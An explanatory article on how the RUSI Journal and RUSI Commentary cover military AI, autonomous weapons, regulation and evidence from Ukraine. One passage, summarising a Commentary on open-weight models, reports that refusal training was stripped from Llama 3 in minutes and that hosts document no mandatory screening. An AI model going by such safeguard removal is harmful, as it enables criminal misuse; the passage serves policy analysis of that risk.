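# RUSI Journal and RUSI Commentary on Military AI and Autonomous Weapons

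## What the RUSI Journal and RUSI Commentary are

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a British think tank on defence, security and international affairs, based in Whitehall, the government quarter of London. The Duke of Wellington and his senior colleagues founded it in 1831. Its 1860 royal charter tasked it with promoting "Naval and Military Science and Literature", a purpose its bye-laws still cite (RUSI, 2021). It is a registered charity with further offices in Brussels and Nairobi. RUSI's *Our Purpose* describes it as independent and non-partisan, but it does have a standpoint, since its primary focus, according to RUSI's *Mission and Values*, is the UK's defence and security and the safety of the UK and its partners in NATO and the European Union. Its funders include governments and at least one large arms company.

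Two of RUSI's outlets, the RUSI Journal and RUSI Commentary, publish articles on AI in command, weapons and intelligence. The Journal is an academic periodical, while RUSI calls Commentary a blog. They share the RUSI name and often cover the same subjects, so people can easily cite them as if they carried the same weight.

### The Journal

The RUSI Journal first appeared in 1857 and took its present title in 1972. Routledge, part of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, publishes it for the institute. The publisher's *About this journal* page lists six issues a year, while other listings give seven. In 2026 the editorials for the third and fourth issues came out eight weeks apart, on 13 May and 8 July. The Journal covers military history and all of defence policy, so AI is a small part of what it prints, although it published a special issue on AI in 2019.

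The Journal's core is the research article of 4,000 to 5,000 words, which goes through double-blind peer review, meaning that author and referees don't know each other's identities. The publisher's figures, now a few years old, put the acceptance rate at 46% and the average wait for a first decision at 58 days. They also give an impact factor of 0.7 for 2023, which means that articles from the previous two years drew an average of 0.7 citations each that year. This suggests modest academic influence, but it is little guide to how many officers and officials, who are much of the intended audience, read the Journal.

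In its guidelines for Journal contributors, updated in July 2026, RUSI tells authors that its articles have no formal introduction, methodology or literature review. Readers weighing the evidence may therefore have to search the text and footnotes for details such as how many soldiers an author interviewed and how the author chose them, and may not find them.

Nor does everything in the Journal go to referees. RUSI sets these terms for the Journal's main formats and for Commentary:

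| Format | Length in words | Check before publication | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal research article | 4,000–5,000, sometimes up to 6,000 | Double-blind peer review | Members and subscribers, unless open access |
| Journal feature | Up to 3,000 | Internal review | Members and subscribers by default |
| Journal Professional Insight | 1,200–2,000 | Editorial review | Members and subscribers by default |
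| Commentary | Up to 1,500 | Editing, with at least two people reading | Anyone |

RUSI listed eight pieces as research articles with the RUSI Journal's *Editorial* for the last issue of 2025, and six of them were labelled "members only". An article on drone warfare at low altitude was free to read, but one on electromagnetic operations in Ukraine was not. Authors can make a research article free through an agreement between their university and the publisher, or by paying a charge. Otherwise, non-members have to pay to read it.

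That issue was also the first under a new editor, Kevin Rowlands, who took over from Emma De Angelis after a short gap. De Angelis had run the Journal for 14 years, starting when British debate still centred on counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan. In her farewell, the RUSI Journal's *Editor's Note*, she described fierce competition for readers who can find "excellent (or at least quick)" analysis with a click. Rowlands spent 30 years in the Royal Navy, 20 of them at sea, and left as a captain. He then headed the Royal Navy's Strategic Studies Centre, a think tank inside the Ministry of Defence, according to King's College London's *Kevin Rowlands*, a biography that predates his RUSI post.

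Rowlands promised continuity and more room for practitioners. To provide that room, he introduced a format called Professional Insights in the first issue of 2026. In the RUSI Journal's *Editorial* (2026), he described these as "shorter, pithier papers" from policy-makers and practitioners, with a quicker turnaround and more topical opinion. The first ones dealt with university support for the armed forces, "de-nerding" cyber training, and teaching future leaders Silicon Valley's problem-solving techniques. He also said the number of research articles would not fall.

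The format is useful on a subject like military AI, where a serving officer may know things that no academic does and a slow review can leave an article out of date. But it puts unrefereed opinion in the same journal as refereed research. Since 2026, publication in the RUSI Journal has therefore not guaranteed that a piece was refereed, and readers need to check.

### Commentary

RUSI publishes Commentary several times a week. The *Commentary Contributor Guidelines* ask prospective authors to send the editor, Jonathan Eyal, a pitch of a few short paragraphs that sets out the argument and names the recent event that prompted it. Eyal may reject a pitch because someone else is already writing on the topic, and his approval does not guarantee publication. RUSI then edits the finished article and often asks the author to approve the changes the same day.

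RUSI wants these pieces to be opinionated and intelligible to non-specialists, much like a newspaper op-ed. It asks what evidence supports the argument and wants a hyperlink to a source for every claim, quotation and statistic, though it accepts news stories as sources. RUSI evidently allows some pieces to exceed the word limit. It gives a reading time of 11 minutes for *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, a Commentary of 26 November 2026 by its research fellow Noah Sylvia, which at an ordinary pace means well over 1,500 words.

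Commentary editors give priority to articles that respond to a specific recent event, so a burst of articles on AI targeting follows a war in the headlines, while articles about slow changes with no news hook are harder to get published. Commentary is meant to be published quickly, so its factual claims are only as reliable as the sources they link to.

Most authors are RUSI staff or associates. RUSI may label an outsider's article "Guest Commentary", as it did in August 2026 for *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* by Andreas Urbanski, who says he has worked at Google and at Airbus Defence and Space. The label is not a judgement on the quality of the argument.

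### Whose views they are

Commentary articles end with a notice that the views are the authors' and "do not represent those of RUSI or any other institution". The Journal's policy is to give contributors "the fullest freedom" and hold them solely responsible for their content. RUSI applies the same policy to speakers at its events.

RUSI's authors disagree about military AI, so these disclaimers are more than a formality. Urbanski argued that whichever power can combine AI with robotics and build the result by the million will win a war of machines. Three months later, Sylvia argued that AI and automation had mattered less to Ukraine's successes than joining its systems and data together. In RUSI Newsbrief, a separate members-only publication, Firlej's *It is Time for the UK to Regulate AI Use* called for British rules on AI in autonomous weapons. RUSI has no single position on such weapons,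 so a claim about them in one of its articles is nearly always the author's view rather than RUSI's.

The two outlets are also distinct from RUSI's longer research. RUSI lists Insights Papers (shorter research reports), Research Papers (long ones), monographs and members' briefings under *Publications*. Commentary often draws on this work. Sylvia's article, for instance, links to an Insights Paper on the Digital Targeting Web, the UK programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can strike targets faster. He says the article itself rests on his own observations and conversations in Ukraine. In a case like this, the Commentary gives the argument in brief, and any fuller evidence is in the linked paper.

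### Rules on the authors' own use of AI

RUSI (2026) also issued a policy in February on how its employees, consultants, contractors and interns may use generative AI. They may use it to find background reading, transcribe recordings, summarise texts, sketch outlines and proofread short passages. They may not present research output that AI generated, in whole or in part, as their own. Any research output that AI helped with must carry a disclaimer stating what the AI did. Staff must keep confidential and personal data out of their prompts, and a breach can lead to termination of their contract.

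The Journal has its own AI rules for contributors. Authors must name the model they used and what they used it for, and RUSI runs every submission through plagiarism and AI-detection checks. The rules are slightly inconsistent, because the Journal's sample disclaimer has a line for data analysis, which is not on its list of permitted uses. Commentary's guidelines contain no rule on AI, so its outside authors appear to be covered by neither set of rules.

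### Uncrewed, autonomous and decision-support systems

Much of the confusion in this field comes from vocabulary. In *Recording*, the web page for a filmed discussion of lethal autonomous weapons, RUSI complained that the lack of a clear definition had made informed debate difficult.

A pilot some kilometres away can watch video from a small drone carrying an explosive charge and steer it by radio into a vehicle. The drone is uncrewed because nobody is aboard, but it is not autonomous because a person chooses the target and flies the drone all the way.

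An enemy can jam the radio link as a drone closes in, so engineers have developed software that recognises objects in the camera picture and steers the drone for the last stretch. In June 2026, pilots in Ukraine still flew drones by hand and neural networks guided the end of the flight, according to Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report on how jamming was driving the change. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called this "task-level autonomy". The pilot still picks the target, so a person remains in the loop, meaning that the machine does not strike without human approval. However, if the link is gone, the pilot may be unable to call the drone off.

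In the last case, someone launches the drone towards an area, and the software searches the area, chooses a vehicle and attacks it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, described a Swedish drone that did this in September 2026 or shortly before, using a map that a human had drawn. A drone used in this way is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. This is true even though a human drew the map. As Watts told a parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, such a weapon strikes types of target that people specified beforehand, within limits that people set.

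The same hardware can be used in more than one of these ways. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory engage enemy drones by themselves, but Sylvia reports that crews rarely if ever use that mode, and remote operators aim the guns. A brochure that lists an autonomous mode is therefore poor evidence that anyone uses it in combat.

British officials have at times used a much stricter definition of autonomy. A Ministry of Defence doctrine publication, since withdrawn, reserved the words "fully autonomous" for machines able to understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. Watts objected that technology might never meet this standard and that many other states did not use it. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, pointed out that the broad definition covers some existing weapons, while the strict one seems to cover only some highly sophisticated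 AI of the future. The ministry's assurance that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons therefore ruled out much less than it appeared to. The Swedish drone would count as non-autonomous under the old British wording. The government has since declined to adopt any official definition.

RUSI's authors do not share a definition of lethal autonomous weapons either. *Leadership Challenges from the Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2021 Journal article, defined them as robotic weapons able to "sense and act unilaterally" depending on their programming, which is close to the broad definition.

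Decision-support systems are software for people in a headquarters and do not themselves fly or fire. The best-known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 strikes on Iran. Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Sylvia describe it in a Commentary from the same year, *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. Maven combines data from many sources on one screen and helps staff identify objects, compare plans, match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians. It does not simply turn raw data into approved targets. A person formally makes the decision, and the weapon used may be an ordinary missile with no AI in it. But this does not settle how much that person really decides when the software offers targets faster than anyone can examine them. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia warn that the technology may come to drive human decisions instead of supporting them.

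## Arguments about AI in command, weapons and intelligence

RUSI's authors were asking how much commanders using AI would really decide, long before they could observe this in a war. They reasoned from what the technology could do, what the law requires and how armies fight. Such reasoning can show that a danger is possible and how it might arise, but not how often it occurs, and it becomes dated as the technology changes.

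### The 2018 conference

On 7 November 2018, RUSI gathered about 90 delegates from armed forces, government, industry, universities and charities to discuss machines designed to kill. Roberts (2018), then head of RUSI's military sciences group, wrote a sceptical account of the day in *Lethal Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Western armed forces assumed that AI would bring a "revolution in military affairs", a change that overturns how wars are fought. Roberts saw no evidence for this and thought AI was more likely to improve the existing way of fighting.

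Roberts's objections were practical. Nobody had shown that autonomous systems would cost less than the people they replaced. A drone might beat a crewed aircraft in a dogfight, but it must first reach the fight, and the distance determines its size and performance. Enemies could already jam its radio link or disable its processor with an electromagnetic pulse. Coders alone could not turn policy into software. He asked how anyone would program the "right" response to an eight-year-old child who is passing targeting information to terrorists.

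Some of Roberts's claims have dated badly. He described AI as better than people only at specific tasks such as the board game Go, and he doubted that one system could combine qualitative and quantitative intelligence analysis within 30 years. Eight years later, general-purpose language models handle written reports and figures together. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026) cites press reports that US forces used one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran. Roberts also complained that others lacked evidence, but his own report has only five footnotes, two of which lead to companies' "about us" pages.

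Roberts's questions about responsibility have held up better. Politicians sometimes choose a worse option because it gives the other side room to back down, and Roberts said that nobody was working on how to build this into a machine. He also asked whether a human would be in control or just a figurehead in a "hyperwar", where machines decide faster than people can assess. He pointed out that states fighting for survival tend to relax their ethics. This raises the question of whether a weapon's software should allow for that, since the state would then be planning in peacetime to drop the values it says it is defending.

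### Will machines push people out of the loop?

A year later, the Journal published its double issue on AI, which guest editors Dear and Hossaini (2019) introduced in *The AI Special Issue*. Keith Dear is a former RAF intelligence officer with a doctorate in experimental psychology. He has advised the prime minister on defence modernisation, and RUSI's *Dr Keith Dear* lists him as managing director of a technology centre at Fujitsu, so he knows both the buyers and the sellers of this technology.

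Dear, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, predicted four changes to how defence and security officials make decisions. In the article's abstract he gives them as follows:

- Predictive analytics will allow much earlier intervention, which he calls "cognitive manoeuvre".
- Machines will outperform people in more and more domains, which will force people to take themselves out of the loop.
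- Machines will give advice that is correct but difficult to explain.
- In the short term, decision-makers will have to be far more rigorous. To compare their judgement with a machine's, they will need to spell out the mental models behind it.

The prediction about the loop is the boldest, and it depends on two conditions. The first, a technological one, is that machines actually do better than people. RUSI illustrated the article with a chess game between a person and a machine, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A commander can't refight a battle to see whether the software's plan would have gone better. So while it is fairly easy to prove that a machine is better at spotting vehicles in photographs, it is very hard to prove that it is better at judging whether to attack.

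The other premise is that people will give way to the better performer, which they might do if they fear a faster enemy. But Dear's own prediction about unexplainable advice gives a reason to doubt this, because an officer who has to answer for a strike has good reason to reject advice he can't explain, even if it is correct.

Dear would be proved wrong if armies still insisted on a person approving each action in a task where machines had clearly beaten people for years and the delay led to deaths. The Ukrainian turret crews who rarely switch on the autonomous mode are weak evidence against him, since the mode may not work well enough yet.

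Others have argued against replacing commanders. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, which refers to the "observe, orient, decide, act" model of combat decisions, James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, argued that AI cannot reliably or safely complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He thinks that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important. *AI Won’t Replace the General* (2025), an Alan Turing Institute study of British battlefield command, drew on interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and people leading AI adoption. It listed technological limits and legal accountability among the obstacles. It predicted that AI would change command posts and even military identity, but not in a steady progression.

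These authors disagree with Dear less than it seems, because they write about generals and strategy while he writes about a growing number of domains. Both could be right for a long time. Johnson's "cannot" is also a claim about technology, so it needs rechecking with each generation of models.

Even if people stay in the loop, AI may change what they choose. The RUSI Commentary article *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* argues that human-machine teams will favour positional warfare, in which an army occupies ground that the enemy must attack at a disadvantage, then wears the attackers down. AI can model losses of people and equipment because they can be counted, but the article holds that the premises of manoeuvre warfare, which relies on surprise and on breaking the enemy's cohesion, cannot be explained to machines. That describes older modelling software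 better than language models, which can at least discuss surprise and morale. War games could test whether language models judge surprise and morale well by comparing the plans that staffs make with and without AI.

### What unsupervised weapons do to commanders

In *Leadership Challenges from the Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2021 Journal article, Paddy Walker worries that people who step out of the loop may lose the ability to step back in. He notes in the abstract that some weapons already in service are semi-autonomous, and that fully autonomous ones would need a marked improvement in both hardware and software. Walker argues that once armies had fully autonomous weapons, commanders would be responsible for fights they did not supervise, which might degrade their craft.

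The last step in Walker's argument is a claim about people, and it is plausible because skills fade without practice. A commander who no longer follows each engagement also has fewer chances to notice that something is going wrong. But commanders might instead improve if making fewer small decisions left them more attention for large ones. An army could test this by training two groups of officers, one with autonomous weapons and one without, then comparing how both groups command without them. If the first group did as well as the second, that would count against Walker's claim.

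How much the loss of human skill matters depends on whether Dear is right. If machines reliably outperform people, an army can tolerate some of that loss, just as it can tolerate officers who navigate poorly by the stars. But it still needs those skills if an enemy can jam or disable the machines mid-battle, as Roberts warned.

Walker also has a public position on these weapons. He is a director of Article 36, a charity that works to reduce harm to civilians from weapons, and used to co-chair the London committee of Human Rights Watch, according to Defence IQ's *Dr. Paddy Walker*. His 2025 book is subtitled *Why We Need Humans on the Battlefield*. In the RUSI podcast episode *Autonomous Systems and The Future of Warfare*, he and the political theorist Elke Schwarz gave a more technical reason for caution. They said sellers market these systems as revolutionary, but poor data, technical vulnerabilities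 and the difficulty of integrating people and machines leave their effectiveness uncertain.

### Drone swarms and nuclear escalation

Johnson (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, was concerned with what these weapons might do to relations between nuclear powers. The outline below combines the abstract of that Journal article with the abstract of a parallel paper, Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence*:

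1. AI gives autonomous weapons, above all drones in swarms, more range, accuracy, mass, coordination, intelligence and speed.
2. Conventional weapons with these advantages can threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.
3. States mix nuclear and non-nuclear weapons together, so an attack on the latter can escalate by accident.
4. Faster fighting makes a crisis less stable.
5. A government that expects to lose its weapons may feel that it has to use them first.

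He adds a danger that needs no such calculation, which is that states may deploy autonomous weapons that are unreliable, unverified and unsafe.

The early steps are about technology, and they depend on true swarming, in which drones adapt to events and coordinate among themselves without a central controller. Authors summarised by the Royal Australian Air Force distinguish this from the use of large numbers of drones, and say that no military has it in operation. Control has improved, though. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 Commentary, compares a 2007 study's prediction that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, with today's figure of 100. It is also unclear whether a swarm could do much to a buried missile silo or a submarine at sea. Roberts's point about physics applies here, because small drones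 carry small warheads and don't fly far. Mobile launchers and parked bombers look more exposed.

The final step in Johnson's argument, about how people would react, is the weakest. A government that fears for its nuclear weapons can fire them, but it can also hide them, move them, guard them better or build more. The argument requires time pressure to rule out these alternatives, which is more believable in the middle of a war than in the years before one, when governments can see the threat coming.

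His conclusion is hard to refute directly, because decades could pass without nuclear war even if the risk had risen. The intermediate steps in his argument are easier to check. If nuclear powers responded to swarms by dispersing and protecting their forces, without loosening their launch rules, his argument would be much weaker.

### Companies, rules and bans

In the 2019 double issue, *Resolving the Battle over Artificial Intelligence in War* (Lewis 2019) examined the strained relationship between the Pentagon and the technology industry. Lewis explained in the abstract that these tensions put US strategy at risk because it relied on AI for a military edge. He proposed an action plan for better dialogue that would give both sides a shared understanding of the risks and leave each company to choose its own path.

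The dispute of early 2026 suggests that the quarrel is not largely a misunderstanding. As Hiebert recounts it, Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could be sure that the weapons wouldn't misfire on civilians or friendly troops. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, barring it from business with military contractors, and made a deal with its rival OpenAI the same day. The two sides seem to have understood each other well enough but disagreed about who sets the terms, and more dialogue doesn't settle that.

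Firlej argued in RUSI Newsbrief in 2023, while a parliamentary committee was examining AI in weapons, that the British state should set rules for AI in weapons. He said this would follow the American lead, give allies a shared framework and show moral leadership. He started from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon had updated that January to cover AI and to require a more detailed review before forces field such a weapon.

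US policy is now moving in a different direction. Hiebert reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US advocacy paper, asks Congress to write a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions into law. A directive is only department policy, which the department can rewrite. The change in US policy doesn't affect Firlej's moral argument, but it weakens his argument about allies, since strict British rules might now separate Britain from its main ally.

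Britain has relied on guidance and broad assurances. The Ministry of Defence's ethical guidance, JSP 936, ties the use of AI to compliance with the laws of war, as RUSI's Noah Sylvia explained at an event held by UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations. In 2024 the UK government told the UN that it had no weapons that operate without "context appropriate human involvement". *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, published earlier by the charity Article 36, had objected that this phrase "could mean almost anything". The criticism is fair, because nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it has broken so vague an assurance.

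ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross on 3 December, proposes banning autonomous weapons aimed at people. The directive that Firlej admired regulates how a state reviews and fields a weapon, whereas this ban would depend on the target. A turret that shoots down drones by itself would presumably stay legal, while software that picks out soldiers would not, however accurate it was. Better technology therefore can't answer the moral objection. The line is hard to draw, since a drone that hunts vehicles will usually kill whoever is inside.

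Less than two weeks before the post, governments had failed to agree on something much less ambitious. At a UN weapons conference in Geneva, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to suggest rules, which may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

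Critics of both approaches reply that rules the main military powers don't accept will bind only countries already willing to show restraint. Hiebert notes that 35 of 85 countries signed the joint declaration at the third summit on responsible military AI, in Spain, and that China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not. The UK's Strategic Defence Review warns that competitors are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", a line quoted in the Commons in June 2025 and recorded in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that most proposed restrictions are well intentioned but often ill informed, and likely to weaken national security and lead to deaths.

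This reply is strong only if restraint reduces fighting power. ARI argues that it doesn't, and defends a legal minimum of human involvement as a way to preserve military effectiveness. A country loses little by unilaterally banning a weapon that often hits the wrong target or its own side, but it may lose a great deal by banning one that wins engagements because people are out of the loop. The effect of restraint will differ between weapons, so a general argument for or against rules can't settle the question.

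Hiebert argues that middle powers should write a code anyway and keep to it until the large powers see its value. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines partly supports him, because most countries joined it without the United States, Russia or China. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that a ban without the great powers can last for decades and then lose the members in most danger.

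### Intelligence and open-weight models

Intelligence agencies also use AI to sift data, and their targets have reason to fool it. Phillips and Pohl (2020), in *Countering Intelligence Algorithms*, approached this through decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In general terms, the designers of a program that flags suspects or suspicious shipments have to choose a rule for weighing how likely a threat is against how much it matters. An opponent who works out the rule can stay just below the threshold for being flagged, or send decoys above it to waste analysts' time. The obvious defences are to keep the rule secret and change it often, but both make the program harder for outsiders to check.

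AI is also available to criminals. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a RUSI Commentary by George Balston published on 18 September 2026, examines models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. A developer can repair a closed model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

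Balston describes two kinds of safeguard. One is training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and it is easy to remove. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, removed it from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes for less than a dollar, and from a much larger version in well under an hour. The other is separate software that screens requests and answers. Balston's article reviews the published documentation of five companies that host open-weight models, and none of them documented mandatory screening of all requests and answers.

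Criminals can also run a model on their own machines, which leaves few others who might notice what they are doing. Balston estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model released in July 2026 costs roughly £220,000–260,000 to buy or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. That cost would stop a lone fraudster but probably not a large scam operation.

He wants the UK to clarify, before criminal use becomes routine, how its investigatory powers laws, which let police and intelligence agencies intercept communications and obtain data, apply to these models. His technical premises are well supported, but his premise that criminals will switch to these models is a forecast, and he acknowledges that most documented criminal use has so far involved closed models. Criminals may stay with closed models if they are better and cheaper, even though the developer may be watching. But clarifying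 the law takes little effort, so his recommendation is sensible even if criminals are slow to switch.

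## Evidence from the wars in Ukraine and Iran

### AI's narrow jobs in Ukraine

By 2026, RUSI's writers could study how armies were using AI in war. The most direct account is Noah Sylvia's Commentary of November 2026, *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*. Sylvia doesn't say how many people he spoke to in Ukraine, when he spoke to them or which units they were in, so readers can't tell how typical they were.

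Sylvia found that Ukraine's forces use AI widely, but mostly for small jobs. Software on drones and sensors recognises and tracks objects in video. Simple models help drones find their way when the enemy blocks satellite navigation. Headquarters staff use AI to combine intelligence and develop targets, and more teams are trying out tools that propose plans. Sylvia thinks the planning tools help only in the few places where the right data are available, staff know the model's weaknesses and the model is good enough to be worth the trouble.

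AI systems that each do a small job can still matter in large numbers. Sylvia links to a Ukrainian defence ministry page with a headline saying that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision already strike targets. In Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, the government also promotes Avengers, which detects targets automatically. But detecting a tank in a video feed is a much smaller task than deciding whether to attack it.

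He attributes the narrowness to a lack of data. A model needs many good examples to learn from and a reliable data feed once it is in use. Ukraine's forces and their innovation are fairly decentralised, which makes it hard to get steady data even for routine awareness of the battlefield. He therefore ranks joined-up systems above AI.

That ranking is hard to test because, by his own account, AI depends on joined-up data. If an army needs two things and lacks one, the missing one will always look more important. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that a lack of joined-up data is currently the main limit on AI in Ukraine.

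### Why people still aim the Sky Sentinel

The Sky Sentinel is an anti-drone turret that remote operators normally aim. Technicians and users told Sylvia that its autonomous mode was immature and largely ineffective because developers lacked good data to train it.

The targets also keep changing. *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a RUSI Commentary by Robert Tollast published the day before Sylvia's, reported that Russia's jet-powered mini cruise missiles had outpaced Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. A turret trained on footage of slower, propeller-driven drones may misjudge a jet, so developers would have to collect new footage, retrain the model and test it again. Sylvia expects the cost and complexity of this work to keep people at the controls for some time.

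The turret ought to suit autonomy, because its targets have nobody on board, which gives crews fewer moral and legal reasons to hold back, and because a slow human reaction can let a drone through. If crews still prefer to aim by hand, the most likely reason is that it works better. So the turret doesn't yet test Dear's prediction about the loop, and it is only one weapon. The problem is different for drones that attack ground vehicles, because trucks and tanks change less from month to month than drones do but can be hidden under trees and nets.

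Research from outside RUSI supports Sylvia's account of the present. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from an AI governance research institute, finds that general-purpose AI can't yet match human drone operators. Small models are fast but can't handle many of the complex decisions in battle. Large models can weigh context, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and haven't proved reliable in changing conditions. GovAI therefore advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots.

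GovAI is less supportive of Sylvia's forecast. It puts more weight on computing power, because more capable models need heavier, more expensive chips that drain the battery faster. If current trends hold, it expects models as capable as today's best to fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest. A model that fits on a drone may still be ineffective in combat, but a general-purpose model might need far fewer examples of each new missile than the turret's software does, which would ease the problem Sylvia describes.

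Some drones reportedly have more autonomy than the systems Sylvia saw. The Swedish drone that Amir described had picked its own target by September 2026. McCabe (2026), in *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study for the US think tank CSIS, says Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia have included AI-enabled drones. Neither report contradicts Sylvia, who was describing what is common. One strike shows only that a drone can choose a target, and "AI-enabled" might mean only that software helps with navigation. Comparing hit rates for piloted and autonomous drones on the same stretch of front would test his view much better.

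### DELTA and its data

Sylvia's main example of integration is DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management platform. The New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* traces it to 2014, when volunteers fighting Russian-backed separatists experimented with reconnaissance drones to improve artillery targeting. DELTA's first application was a digital map. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how the platform grew into a set of applications that supports nearly the whole Ukrainian military. Soldiers can open DELTA on a phone, tablet or laptop.

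Sylvia focuses more on how the data move. Ukraine keeps the platform on very large cloud data centres abroad, and holds some applications and data locally where speed matters. Users typically connect through a web browser. Millions of users, systems and sensors add and retrieve data, so a vehicle that one unit reports can appear on the screen of another unit with a weapon in range.

He draws two lessons for the UK's Digital Targeting Web: the software connecting different systems should be flexible, and somebody needs strong authority to implement the programme. The second lesson seems to conflict with the CSIS account, which credits DELTA's progress to its bottom-up growth and contrasts this with a centrally managed US programme. Both could be right if soldiers and volunteers found out what was useful and a central authority then got everyone else to connect to it. A country that copied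 only the central authority might impose software that soldiers at the front don't want.

Accounts also differ on how well DELTA copes with a bad connection. Sylvia says the browser version typically needs a resilient link with moderate bandwidth. One of the journalist David Kirichenko's interviewees said DELTA can work offline and called this a huge advantage over Palantir's software. The two sources may mean different functions, since a saved map can work without a link but a live video feed can't. Any army thinking of buying DELTA should find out which functions still work under jamming.

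Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use DELTA, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, two days before Sylvia's article. Germany will adapt the platform and help build new features, but it won't get access to Ukraine's combat data. If Sylvia is right about data, this will limit what Germany can do with AI, because it will lack the wartime examples from which models could learn.

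### Drone losses and casualty figures

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, RUSI's specialists in land warfare, have produced a series of reports from fieldwork in Ukraine. In *Meatgrinder*, published in May 2023, they put Ukraine's drone losses at about 10,000 a month. Their report of February 2025, RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, surveyed the fighting in 2024 and gave these figures for small battlefield drones:

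- Between 60% and 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their target. The rate depended on the part of the front and the pilot's skill.
- Most of those that did hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it.
- Even so, small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

The figures are consistent because the drones are cheap and numerous. If Ukraine sends 100 drones at armoured vehicles, 20 to 40 reach them, and fewer than half of those destroy anything. Destroying fewer than 20 vehicles may still be a good return when each drone costs a tiny fraction of the price of a tank.

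On 9 September 2026, RUSI released a podcast episode, *The Future of War*, in which the Journal's editor, Kevin Rowlands, interviewed David Petraeus. Petraeus is a retired US general, a former CIA director and RUSI's Senior Vice-President. According to the episode's web page, which cites no source, uncrewed systems now cause nearly 90% of Russian deaths and injuries on the front line. Petraeus argues that this change requires an overhaul of doctrine, force structure, training, procurement and personnel.

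The figure is roughly in line with others. Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026) summarises Reuters reporting that drones' share of casualties rose from under 10% to 80% over four years. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

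The ministry's count deserves some suspicion, however. It works out at about 30,000 casualties a month from drones alone, while McCabe estimates 1.4 million Russian casualties from all causes by mid-2026, or about 27,000 a month over the whole war. Either Russian losses rose sharply in 2026, or the ministry overcounts, or both. It's also unclear who counts as wounded. Rushton's figure for March, the worst month, covers soldiers "killed or irrecoverably wounded", which would leave out anyone who recovered.

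Even a perfect count of drone casualties wouldn't measure autonomy, because it would combine deaths caused by piloted drones, drones that software steers for the last stretch, and drones that find their own targets. If the artillery ran out of shells, drones' share of casualties could reach 100% even if every drone had a pilot. Measuring autonomy would require recording who or what chose each target, and whether a person could still have called off the attack.

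The failure rate that Watling and Reynolds report is more useful here. Software that can finish an attack without a radio link could help a great deal if jamming brings down many of the drones, but it would help less if most of them fail because of bad weather, faulty parts or poor flying.

Watling is wary of the larger claims. In Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*, he said that drones play a critical role but are not "in, and of themselves, the future". The page for the Petraeus episode states that traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped. But Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found Ukrainian forces developing new ways to combine different arms in the attack. Manoeuvre may therefore be changing rather than ending, and scrapping tanks on the basis of a casualty percentage could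 be a mistake.

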